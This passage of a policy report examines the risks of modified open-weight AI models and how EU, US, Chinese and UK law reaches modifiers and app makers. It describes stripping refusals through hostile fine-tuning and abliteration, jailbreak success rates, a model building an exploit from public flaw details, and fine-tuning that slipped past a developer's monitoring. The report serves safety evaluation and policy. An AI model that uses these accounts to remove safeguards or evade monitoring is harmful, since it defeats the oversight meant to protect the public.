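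Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model has "High" capability in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below High in both domains. They also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

In biology, hostile training raised the scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. It was still worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. On a separate set of tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

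The training barely improved gpt-oss at cybersecurity. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3. Without hints, no model completed any of five simulated network attacks. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in such general skills, so hacking practice had less left to improve.

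The researchers also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer, but hundreds of failed attempts on somebody else's live system would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High in either domain, even after hostile training. These results are much better evidence about modified copies than a refusal rate. But OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also chose the threshold, ran the training and judged the results.

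### Other open models as a yardstick

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models people could already download, and concluded that it might add slightly to biological capability but would not advance the frontier substantially. They had not given the other models hostile training or the same tools, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. This error strengthens their conclusion, because gpt-oss's advantage was probably smaller than it appeared.

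If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, it would also have had a weaker case that releasing gpt-oss added little. SecureBio found that the hostile version of gpt-oss generally did better than an unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open-weight model available when SecureBio began its work. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was still testing, and OpenAI's follow-up found them competitive with the hostile gpt-oss.

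Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone. Suppose each of ten new open-weight models scores three points higher on a dangerous task than the best one before it. Every developer could truthfully say that its release added little, yet the best open-weight score would have risen by 30 points. A fixed threshold such as High would eventually stop this rise if developers kept to it.

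### What outside reviewers said

Three outside parties reviewed the method: SecureBio, the AI evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), they received an early draft and some unpublished details, and could question the researchers for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked highly urgent. As a result, OpenAI added training data on finding faults in protocols and a new test built from protocols not available online.

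OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations, including one to run all the tests with a scaffold that picks the best of several attempts. OpenAI expected little further gain from this. It also rejected a recommendation to drop a protocol test from the threshold because the test represented real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test, saying that no other test gave the same signal.

The third is the most relevant to misuse. The reviewers wanted to know how far an open model could fill the gaps left by a closed model's refusals, since an attacker can use both. OpenAI replied that its tests mostly use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, which closed models rarely refuse, so the comparison would show little. That is a fair reason not to run the comparison on those tests, but it leaves the reviewers' question unanswered.

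### The official assessment of Kimi K3

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot began offering the model through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before that deadline.

ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

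The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models did so six and seven times. The network had no active defenders and had been built with a route for the attacker to follow, so real companies would be harder to attack.

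One success in ten attempts shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but not how reliably. The result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. Even a low success rate offers little protection when attempts are cheap. UK AISI estimated that a full run on this network cost about $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. At that price, an attacker who succeeds once in ten runs would spend an average of $460 per success.

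Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. This is alarming, but it means the capability scores better predict what a copy without refusals could do. If the served version hardly refused, removing its refusals should not raise its scores much. The scores are less informative about a copy that someone trains further.

Because the weights were not yet public, the institutes had to test the version Moonshot served. They say the hosting arrangements limited them to a selection of cyber tests. UK AISI and CAISI estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone. They reported no biology tests and no tests of modified copies.

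The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's cyber scores may be low because of how it was trained. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable model. Those answers would contain little about hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, Kimi K3 may lack training data more than underlying ability, and someone with suitable data could modify the model to improve its scores. Hostile training of the kind OpenAI did would help check how much it could improve.

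Having the weights has not led CAISI to test modified copies either. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, evaluators downloaded the model and ran it on servers they controlled, about three weeks after its release. They left its trained refusals in place and state that they did not test any model with its refusals removed. They describe their safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because they tried to get past the refusals only with prompts.

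In that assessment, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that involved building an exploit. As with Kimi K3, its cyber scores should therefore carry over fairly well to stripped copies. Its biology results are less useful for predicting how much accurate help a stripped copy could give, because CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. CAISI's earlier test of Kimi K2 Thinking, in late 2025, covered general capabilities and political censorship.

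### How far do open models trail closed ones?

Evaluators can also forecast what open-weight models will be able to do by testing closed models without their safeguards. If open models reach the same level a few months later, these tests give early warning of what people could do with a downloaded model after removing its safeguards.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models trail closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability. The institute tested models on several simulated networks and on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks. In earlier internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 were six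 to ten months behind.

The institute considers the network result weaker evidence because it used only a few networks and could not tell whether a model had stalled because it lacked hacking skill or persistence. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to tune its set-up to them. The estimate covers only hacking. UK AISI intended to test Kimi K3 in the same way once the weights were public, but does not appear to have published a result.

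Later estimates for GLM-5.3, the next model from Z.ai, vary. NIST put it about four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used Epoch AI's index and found that the same model was further behind. A difference of two to three months is unsurprising when each group uses its own tasks, but it is a large part of the time defenders have to prepare.

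The security firm Irregular has also tested GLM-5.3. The Straits Times reports that the model completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks in a separate assessment, but the two sets of attacks were not identical.

Closed models have since moved further ahead on at least one test. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that with their cyber safeguards off, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security than the one Kimi K3 faced and no planted route in. If a delay of four to seven months applied here too, people could download a model with similar skills by the middle of 2027. UK AISI cautions that its estimate does not predict whether open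 models will repeat the biggest recent jumps.

### Testing how hard safeguards are to remove

Tech Against Terrorism has proposed that anyone who publishes the weights of a frontier model should first try to remove its refusals and report the results. If the refusals were easy to remove and the model was very capable, the developer might limit or cancel the release. In July 2026, the group said it knew of no developer that had published such a test for a major open-weight release.

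OpenAI's study is a partial exception, because Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals of gpt-oss and published the outcome. This arguably meets the group's minimum request that developers disclose whether they have tried and what they found. But the researchers removed the refusals to prepare for studying how capable the model could become after hostile training. They also used OpenAI's own training system, so their result does not show how cheaply an amateur could have done the same.

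A test of resistance would measure that effort. Suppose removing one model's refusals costs $20 and leaves its ability intact, while removing another's takes $50,000 of work and reduces its ability by a third. Both models' safeguards can be removed, but far fewer people could remove the second model's, and those who did would have a weakened model.

Newer releases do not seem to have filled the gap. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety and security controls. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, and that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, which measure capability. The work with partners may have included attempts to strip the model's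 refusals, but Z.ai does not appear to have published results from any such attempts.

In September, Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic's researchers also made an altered copy of GLM-5.3 with weaker refusals that could still do most normal tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits commercially from doubts about open ones, so a replication by a government institute would be valuable. Still, its finding is consistent with Irregular's report that the model refused no tasks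 in Irregular's tests.

If an open-weight model has only ordinary trained refusals, evaluators would probably learn more by measuring what it can do without them than by testing whether they can be removed. CAISI says that people who run such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well these withstand prompts. A removal test is more useful when a developer claims to have built safeguards that are harder to remove. Wallace and colleagues expect that developers will need new methods to stop users from tuning models towards certain tasks. Public institutes can check whether such methods work, as UK AISI did when it studied protein models and found that the protection gained by leaving out training data might not survive fine-tuning.

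A removal test is also more conclusive when the safeguards fail. One successful attempt proves that someone can remove them, but even ten failed attempts don't rule out that another would work. A published pass would need to describe the testers' skill, time and money, and it could become outdated as soon as somebody found a method that required less of them. Publishing full details of the test could help attackers, but a developer can report the result without them. Wallace and colleagues described their procedure only in general terms and kept the altered weights private.

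### When the forecast is wrong

GLM-5.3 is a recent example of how quickly further training can make a test outdated. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes all the improvement to additional training. Z.ai announced the model about five weeks after CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2.

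Anthropic tested both versions on its own set of exploit tasks. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 succeeded on none. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, close to the 56 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 built none when the government institutes ran that benchmark, but the results may not be comparable because the testers could have used different settings.

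Z.ai originally developed GLM-5.2 and has far more money than most modifiers, but the model's weights were already public, so another well-funded laboratory could have attempted similar training. The case is also a reason to be careful about generalizing from the gpt-oss study, in which extra hacking practice achieved almost nothing. That study covered one base model, trained by one team with the methods of 2025.

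Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some of what gpt-oss could do because their scaffolds were simple and their training data limited. They found little sign that filtering biological material out of the original training data weakened the model, but thought that restoring that material might still add dangerous knowledge. Tools and techniques have also improved since 2025, and Davidson and colleagues found in their review that such enhancements can improve a model as much as training it with several times the compute would.

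Sometimes new public information is enough to change what a model can do. Anthropic gave a smaller version of GLM-5.3 the published details of a recent Chrome vulnerability and another known flaw, and the model combined them into a working exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention, eight hours of the model's work and $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. Evaluators could not have run this test before those details became public.

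Evaluators can repeat their tests on published weights whenever better methods appear, without the developer's permission. A bad result would warn defenders, but nobody could withdraw the model, as a developer can with a closed one. UK AISI describes the risk from openly releasing dangerous models as "persistent and irreversible". A developer that wants a safety margin therefore has to set it before publication, for example by withholding the weights if hostile training brings the model close to a danger threshold without crossing it.

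## Which modifiers and app makers do current laws reach?

The AI laws in force in 2026 reach few of the people who modify models. Most of these laws use training compute to decide who counts as a developer, and removing a model's refusals takes almost no compute. App makers in the EU and China have duties regardless of who trained their model, but those duties mostly concern labelling and registration unless the app is for a listed sensitive use. Bans and criminal offences can reach further because they depend on what a tool is for.

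### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models and providers of AI systems, such as apps, that contain them. A model provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

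The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another organisation's model becomes the provider of the modified model. Under guidelines the European Commission (2025) published that July, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a difference is that the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

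A common approximation for the compute used to train a language model is

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a modifier would have to use more than 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to cross the line. Fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens, roughly the length of 80 novels, takes 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 500,000 times too little.

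If the modifier trains the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out, so the threshold is a third of the tokens used in the original training, which here would be five trillion. The Commission wanted a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute in a large model than in a small one. Its April 2025 draft had used fixed thresholds, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

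If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. The threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) for any other general-purpose model. If the 70-billion-parameter model had no systemic-risk classification and its compute were unknown, the threshold would fall from five trillion tokens to about 79 billion, which is still far more than most fine-tuning uses.

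A modifier who becomes a provider normally has duties only for the modification. The documentation must cover only what changed, and the copyright policy and data summary only the new data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties.

### What the indicator misses

The one-third rule measures how much training someone added, which is a poor guide to whether the safeguards still work. The fine-tuning that Qi and colleagues used to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals would fall far below the threshold, and abliteration may involve no further training. The rule also misses capability gains that require little training compute, like those Davidson and colleagues reviewed.

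The European Commission could still argue that removing a frontier model's refusals makes the modifier a provider, however little compute it took. The guidelines call the one-third figure only "indicative", and under them a significant change in systemic risk is enough by itself to make someone a provider. But a modifier would surely cite the Commission's *General FAQ* in reply, which says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they pass the one-third mark. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

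A high compute threshold makes sense because a much lower one would impose documentation duties on thousands of people who adapt models to medicine, law or a minority language. It could also impose the full systemic-risk duties on anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. But a compute threshold can't distinguish these harmless modifiers from someone who removes a model's safeguards, because both use very little compute.

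Other parts of the guidelines also affect the downstream layer:

- When a developer uploads a model to a hub, the developer is the provider, not the hub.
- A model reaches the market only through supply "in the course of a commercial activity", which can include giving it away. A hobbyist with no business interest may fall outside the rules even after heavy training.
- If a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's own service, either of them might count as the modifier. Control over the weights may be an important factor.
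- Later training by the original developer does not create a new model in law. If Z.ai supplied GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 in the EU, its further training would belong to the life of one model. An outside laboratory that did the same training would first have to apply the one-third test.

It is harder to tell how the Act applies to merging. Merging uses hardly any compute, but estimates of a merged model's cumulative training compute must include the compute used to train the models it combines. Two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each could therefore produce a merged model above the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It is less clear that the person who merged them would be its provider, because the one-third test is based on the compute used for the modification.

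Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties, but they must still have a copyright policy and provide the data summary. The exemption does not apply if the provider charges for access or the model has systemic risk.

### Composer 2

When the Commission published its April 2025 draft, artificialintelligenceact.eu wrote that no publicly available model met the proposed threshold for modifications. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, released a coding model, Composer 2, that almost certainly met it. After users noticed references to Kimi, Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that, according to the Cursor executive Lee Robinson, Moonshot's base accounted for roughly 25% of Composer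 2's total training compute.

If so, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot had, or nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor's share is even higher for the next version, Composer 2.5, which has the same base model. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*, Cursor says 85% of the compute budget went to its own additional training. That is 5.7 times the remaining compute, or 17 times the threshold.

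Cursor reported these shares itself and may not count compute as the Commission does. For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. Cursor relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which also uses a lot of compute to generate the attempts that the model learns from. Even so, Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of Cursor's reported compute counted.

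Composer 2 may also have crossed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), by Cursor's research team, says that its base model, Kimi K2.5, has 32 billion active parameters per token. If Kimi K2.5 accounts for a quarter of Composer 2's total training compute, Composer 2 passes the threshold when Kimi K2.5 used more than 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 32 billion active parameters, that means training on about 13 trillion tokens. Moonshot has reported that it trained Kimi K2, the earlier model from which it developed K2.5, on 15.5 trillion tokens. On this rough estimate, Cursor would owe the systemic-risk duties for Composer 2, even if Kimi K2.5 was below the threshold.

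Cursor could argue that a model specialised in coding is not general-purpose. The Commission allows exceptions for models that lack significant generality, but a model that can search the web, run commands and write plans would be hard to fit within them.

The technical report supports the one-third rule's assumption that this much training changes what a model can do. Reinforcement learning raised both Composer 2's average score and its best score over several attempts. Greater reliability alone would mostly have raised the average, so Cursor concludes that the model also learned to solve a wider range of problems, though the evidence comes from Cursor's own tests.

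The rule is still a poor check on safeguards, because it covers a company that spent heavily to build a programming tool but not a hobbyist who removes the refusals from Kimi K2.5 and posts the result. The compute share also doesn't show whether the base model's refusals survived Cursor's training.

### What app makers owe in the EU

A company that builds an app on someone else's model, without changing the model much, is usually the provider of an AI system. Its duties depend mainly on what the app is for.

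Since August 2026, chatbot makers have had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. Makers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect. They had until 2 December to add the marking to systems already on the market before 2 August. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Heavier duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists uses in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, along with AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. A business can also take on these duties by changing a system or moving it into a new field. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system designed for ordinary use and later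 repurposed for a high-risk area.

These rules apply regardless of compute, so they could cover a modifier or wrapper that the one-third rule does not cover. However, for most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own system, and the government usually does not test it.

The EU has also postponed these duties through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the duties for listed uses now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. A system for a listed use that is already on the market by 2 December 2027 is covered only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards.

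A homework helper that only explains fractions would probably not be high-risk, while one that a school used to grade pupils probably would be. A talking bear like FoloToy's Kumma would probably not be high-risk either. An AI component in a toy can be high-risk if it has a safety function and the toy needs an outside assessment, but the amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component. It now excludes AI that serves only purposes such as user assistance or convenience, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. FoloToy would have to make clear that the bear is an AI, but the AI Act would not require anyone to test it in hour-long conversations. Product safety and consumer law might still apply.

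The extremist chatbot that Tech Against Terrorism found is a more troubling case. If its seller had customers in the EU, the Act would treat him as a system provider rather than a model provider, because he seems to have done little or no training of his own. He might then have to do little more than tell customers that they were talking to an AI and mark its output as AI-generated. Terrorism laws could apply to him, but that would depend on what he or his customers did with the chatbot.

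### Who enforces the EU rules?

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for model providers and has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

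One set of requests covered safety, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests, but its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

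The AI Office also supervises apps if the app and its model come from the same company or corporate group, or the app is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise almost everyone else. The AI Office therefore supervises OpenAI's ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a small company's app built on a GPT model. If Cursor is the provider of Composer 2, the AI Office would supervise both the model and the coding product built on it.

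This leaves most third-party apps to the authorities that were slowest to prepare. The deadline for member states to tell the Commission which body would act as their single point of contact was August 2025, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a Chinese-language report by 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. App makers can at least demand information about the models they use by complaining to the AI Office if a model provider fails to supply proper documentation.

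### The ban on sexual deepfake systems

The July amendments added a ban that applies regardless of compute. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may place on the EU market a system intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems built for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce this material "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack reasonable safeguards (provisions quoted in Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

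The wording divides responsibility between developers and those who modify their models. A company that releases an image generator with weak filters can break the law even if it never meant the product to make sexual images. If the company had reasonable safeguards and an outsider retrained the model to get around them, enforcement would more naturally target the outsider. The European Union also says in the law's explanatory text that corrective measures should take account of how the provider distributed the system, including open-source releases. A developer that cannot recall downloaded copies therefore need not do everything a website operator could.

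It is less certain whether the ban covers a modifier who publishes only model weights. The ban applies to AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as a component that needs further elements, such as a user interface, to become a system. The reference to open-source releases suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exclude them entirely. The Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on the ban until 8 January 2027.

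The ban also covers people who use a system to make such material, but the Act's definition of a "deployer" excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who makes a deepfake of a classmate at home would therefore be dealt with under criminal law.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the cap is the lower of the two. A one-person business that earns €50,000 a year from a "nudifier" app could be fined at most €3,500, so the power to remove the app from the market is likely to matter more.

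App stores and search engines are also easier to find than the people behind these apps. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission used its powers under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about such apps. This approach is promising for apps that depend on a large store for customers, but it does little about a model that people download from a hub and run at home.

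### Three American state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and the framework under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws aimed at the companies that develop the largest models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. A company could therefore, in principle, become a frontier developer by building on someone else's model.

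SB 53 does not seem to cover a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model already trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The altered copy may still be a frontier model if the original training counts, but the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model, and the hobbyist has used only a tiny fraction of it. Someone who strips a frontier model of its safeguards would therefore have no duty to publish a report on the modified version, unless a court read the definition more broadly.

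Composer 2 shows how much higher the American threshold is. Its total training compute would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only if Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on about 130 trillion tokens, more than eight times the figure it reported for Kimi K2. Composer 2 could therefore carry systemic-risk duties in Europe but none under SB 53. That may change with Cursor's next model, a much larger one that Cursor says it is training from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute. Cursor would then be an original developer under either law.

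SB 53's heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law also focuses on catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The maker of a wrapper does not train a model, so it has no duties under SB 53, and the harm from an unsuitable homework app would be far too small to count as a catastrophe.

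New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 expressly covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also applies to large frontier developers and will require them to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. Outsiders could learn more about base models from those audits, but the audits would not examine third-party apps or copies of a model with the safeguards removed.

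California's earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, dealt directly with derivatives of large models. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model would have taken on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer would have kept some responsibility for what others made from its model. Under SB 53, by contrast, someone can make a cheap derivative without anyone having a specific duty to assess it.

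State laws that regulate a kind of product have a better chance of reaching wrappers. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, applies to anyone who operates a companion chatbot for users in the state, whether or not they trained the model. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must take measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for users they know to be minors. The temporary bans on AI toys in California and New York also regulate the product people use.

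### China's registration of apps

China regulates generative AI mainly as a service offered to the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, providers must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities if their service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The rules apply whether a company offers the service through its own app or through an API.

App makers whose product directly calls an already filed model follow a lighter procedure, registering the app or function with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. By the end of 2024, the regulator had counted 302 filed services, and local offices had registered 105 apps or functions during that year. Providers must also display the name and filing number of the model they use. Customers of Alilo's talking rabbit had to trust an advertisement for that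 information. Even a displayed number does not prove that the app calls the named model.

Because the lighter procedure depends on the word "directly", a company that retrains a filed model before offering it to the public would seem to need its own filing, even if the retraining used little compute. In that respect, the Chinese system is better suited to such small modifications than the EU's one-third rule.

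The assessment behind a filing also covers what a service refuses. A 2024 technical standard called for a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The 5% limit keeps a model from passing by refusing everything, a weakness of Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark. But many of the forbidden answers are political, so a high score is weak evidence that a model will refuse to help with weapons or fraud. A registered app also relies on the filing for its underlying model, though the app's own instructions, memory and tools may change the answers.

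China's filing system does not cover the use of Chinese open-weight models abroad, so it does not apply to someone in Europe who downloads Kimi K2.5 and removes its refusals. The interim measures also do not apply to a company or research institute that develops or uses generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

### British offences on child abuse imagery

British law on child sexual abuse material goes further downstream than any of these rules. Making an indecent image of a child is already a crime in the UK, even if the image is AI-generated. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, extends criminal liability to anyone who makes, adapts, possesses, supplies or offers to supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

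The offence covers "adapting", which is what a modifier does, and has no compute threshold or revenue test. "Possessing" covers someone who downloads such a model and keeps it on a private computer, even if the police find no images. A general image model would not meet the definition merely because it can produce illegal images. Prosecutors would need evidence of what the tool was made or adapted for, which might come from its training data, its name or how its maker advertised it.

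An offence this broad can also obstruct testing, because evaluators who check whether a model can produce such images risk committing a crime. In November 2025, the British government therefore proposed an amendment that would let authorised bodies, including AI developers and child protection organisations, carry out these tests under safeguards. The EU's own ban also allows testing and evaluation if national law provides a defence.

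## What could the original developer be required to do?

Governments that want to reduce the risks from modified models have three broad options, according to Williams and colleagues. They can regulate modifiers directly, which would let a regulator act against a dangerous change but could bring thousands of people and small firms under the rules. They can require original developers to reduce the risks that other people's changes create. Or they can clarify how liability law applies to modifiers or publish voluntary guidance, without passing new rules. They can also combine these options.

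Rules for original developers would cover relatively few companies and build on what some of them already do. Many say they monitor their customers, limit the rate of fine-tuning and test their own models with added scaffolds. A law would extend these practices to companies that have not adopted them. However, the regulator might have no direct power over the person who makes a harmful change. A law that barred only the main company from training on certain data could also leave a loophole, because that company could set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning. Williams and colleagues suggest that the law could close this loophole by holding responsible whoever has economic control of the work.

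### Limits, monitoring and identity checks

A developer that offers fine-tuning as a service can limit how much customers fine-tune its models. In one example from Williams and colleagues, the developer would have to block any fine-tuning that used more than 10% of the original training compute, or make extra checks before allowing it. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a customer could still fine-tune all the weights on up to 1.5 trillion tokens. The limit might stop a company from greatly improving a model's abilities without anyone checking the result. It would not have stopped Qi and colleagues, who spent less than $0.20 on fine-tuning that broke GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Restricting the kind of data customers can use would target misuse better, but the developer would have to inspect what they upload.

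A monitoring duty would require the developer to carry out such inspections and, if it found prohibited changes, to report them to the regulator, cut off the customer or both. It might search the training data for material on chemical or biological weapons, for example, or test whether the customer's copy still refuses harmful requests. Monitoring can also cover wrappers, but it can miss violations. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which researchers used OpenAI's own service to fine-tune GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions, and the company's defences did not detect it. In the case of the toy bear Kumma, OpenAI seems to have acted because of a consumer group's report.

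Closer monitoring also reduces users' privacy. A developer that must prove compliance may store chat logs for long periods, and those logs could include what a patient told a medical app or what a child told a toy.

An identity-check duty would require the developer to vet customers before they fine-tune a model, or only before they do so on a large scale. The developer might have to turn away anyone who had broken the rules before, but it would need a central register to know about offences involving other companies' models. The same checks could apply to app makers. In PIRG's test, four of the five model companies did not ask a would-be toy maker what it planned to build. Asking would be an easy improvement, although an applicant can lie. Resellers make vetting harder, because the developer may vet the reseller and never learn who the app maker is.

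All three duties depend on the developer being able to refuse a request or close an account. It can do neither for weights that people have already downloaded, and Williams and colleagues accept that many of the duties they list would be impractical for open models. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for model providers similarly acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after an open release, and encourages developers to concentrate on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

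### Margins, licences and information

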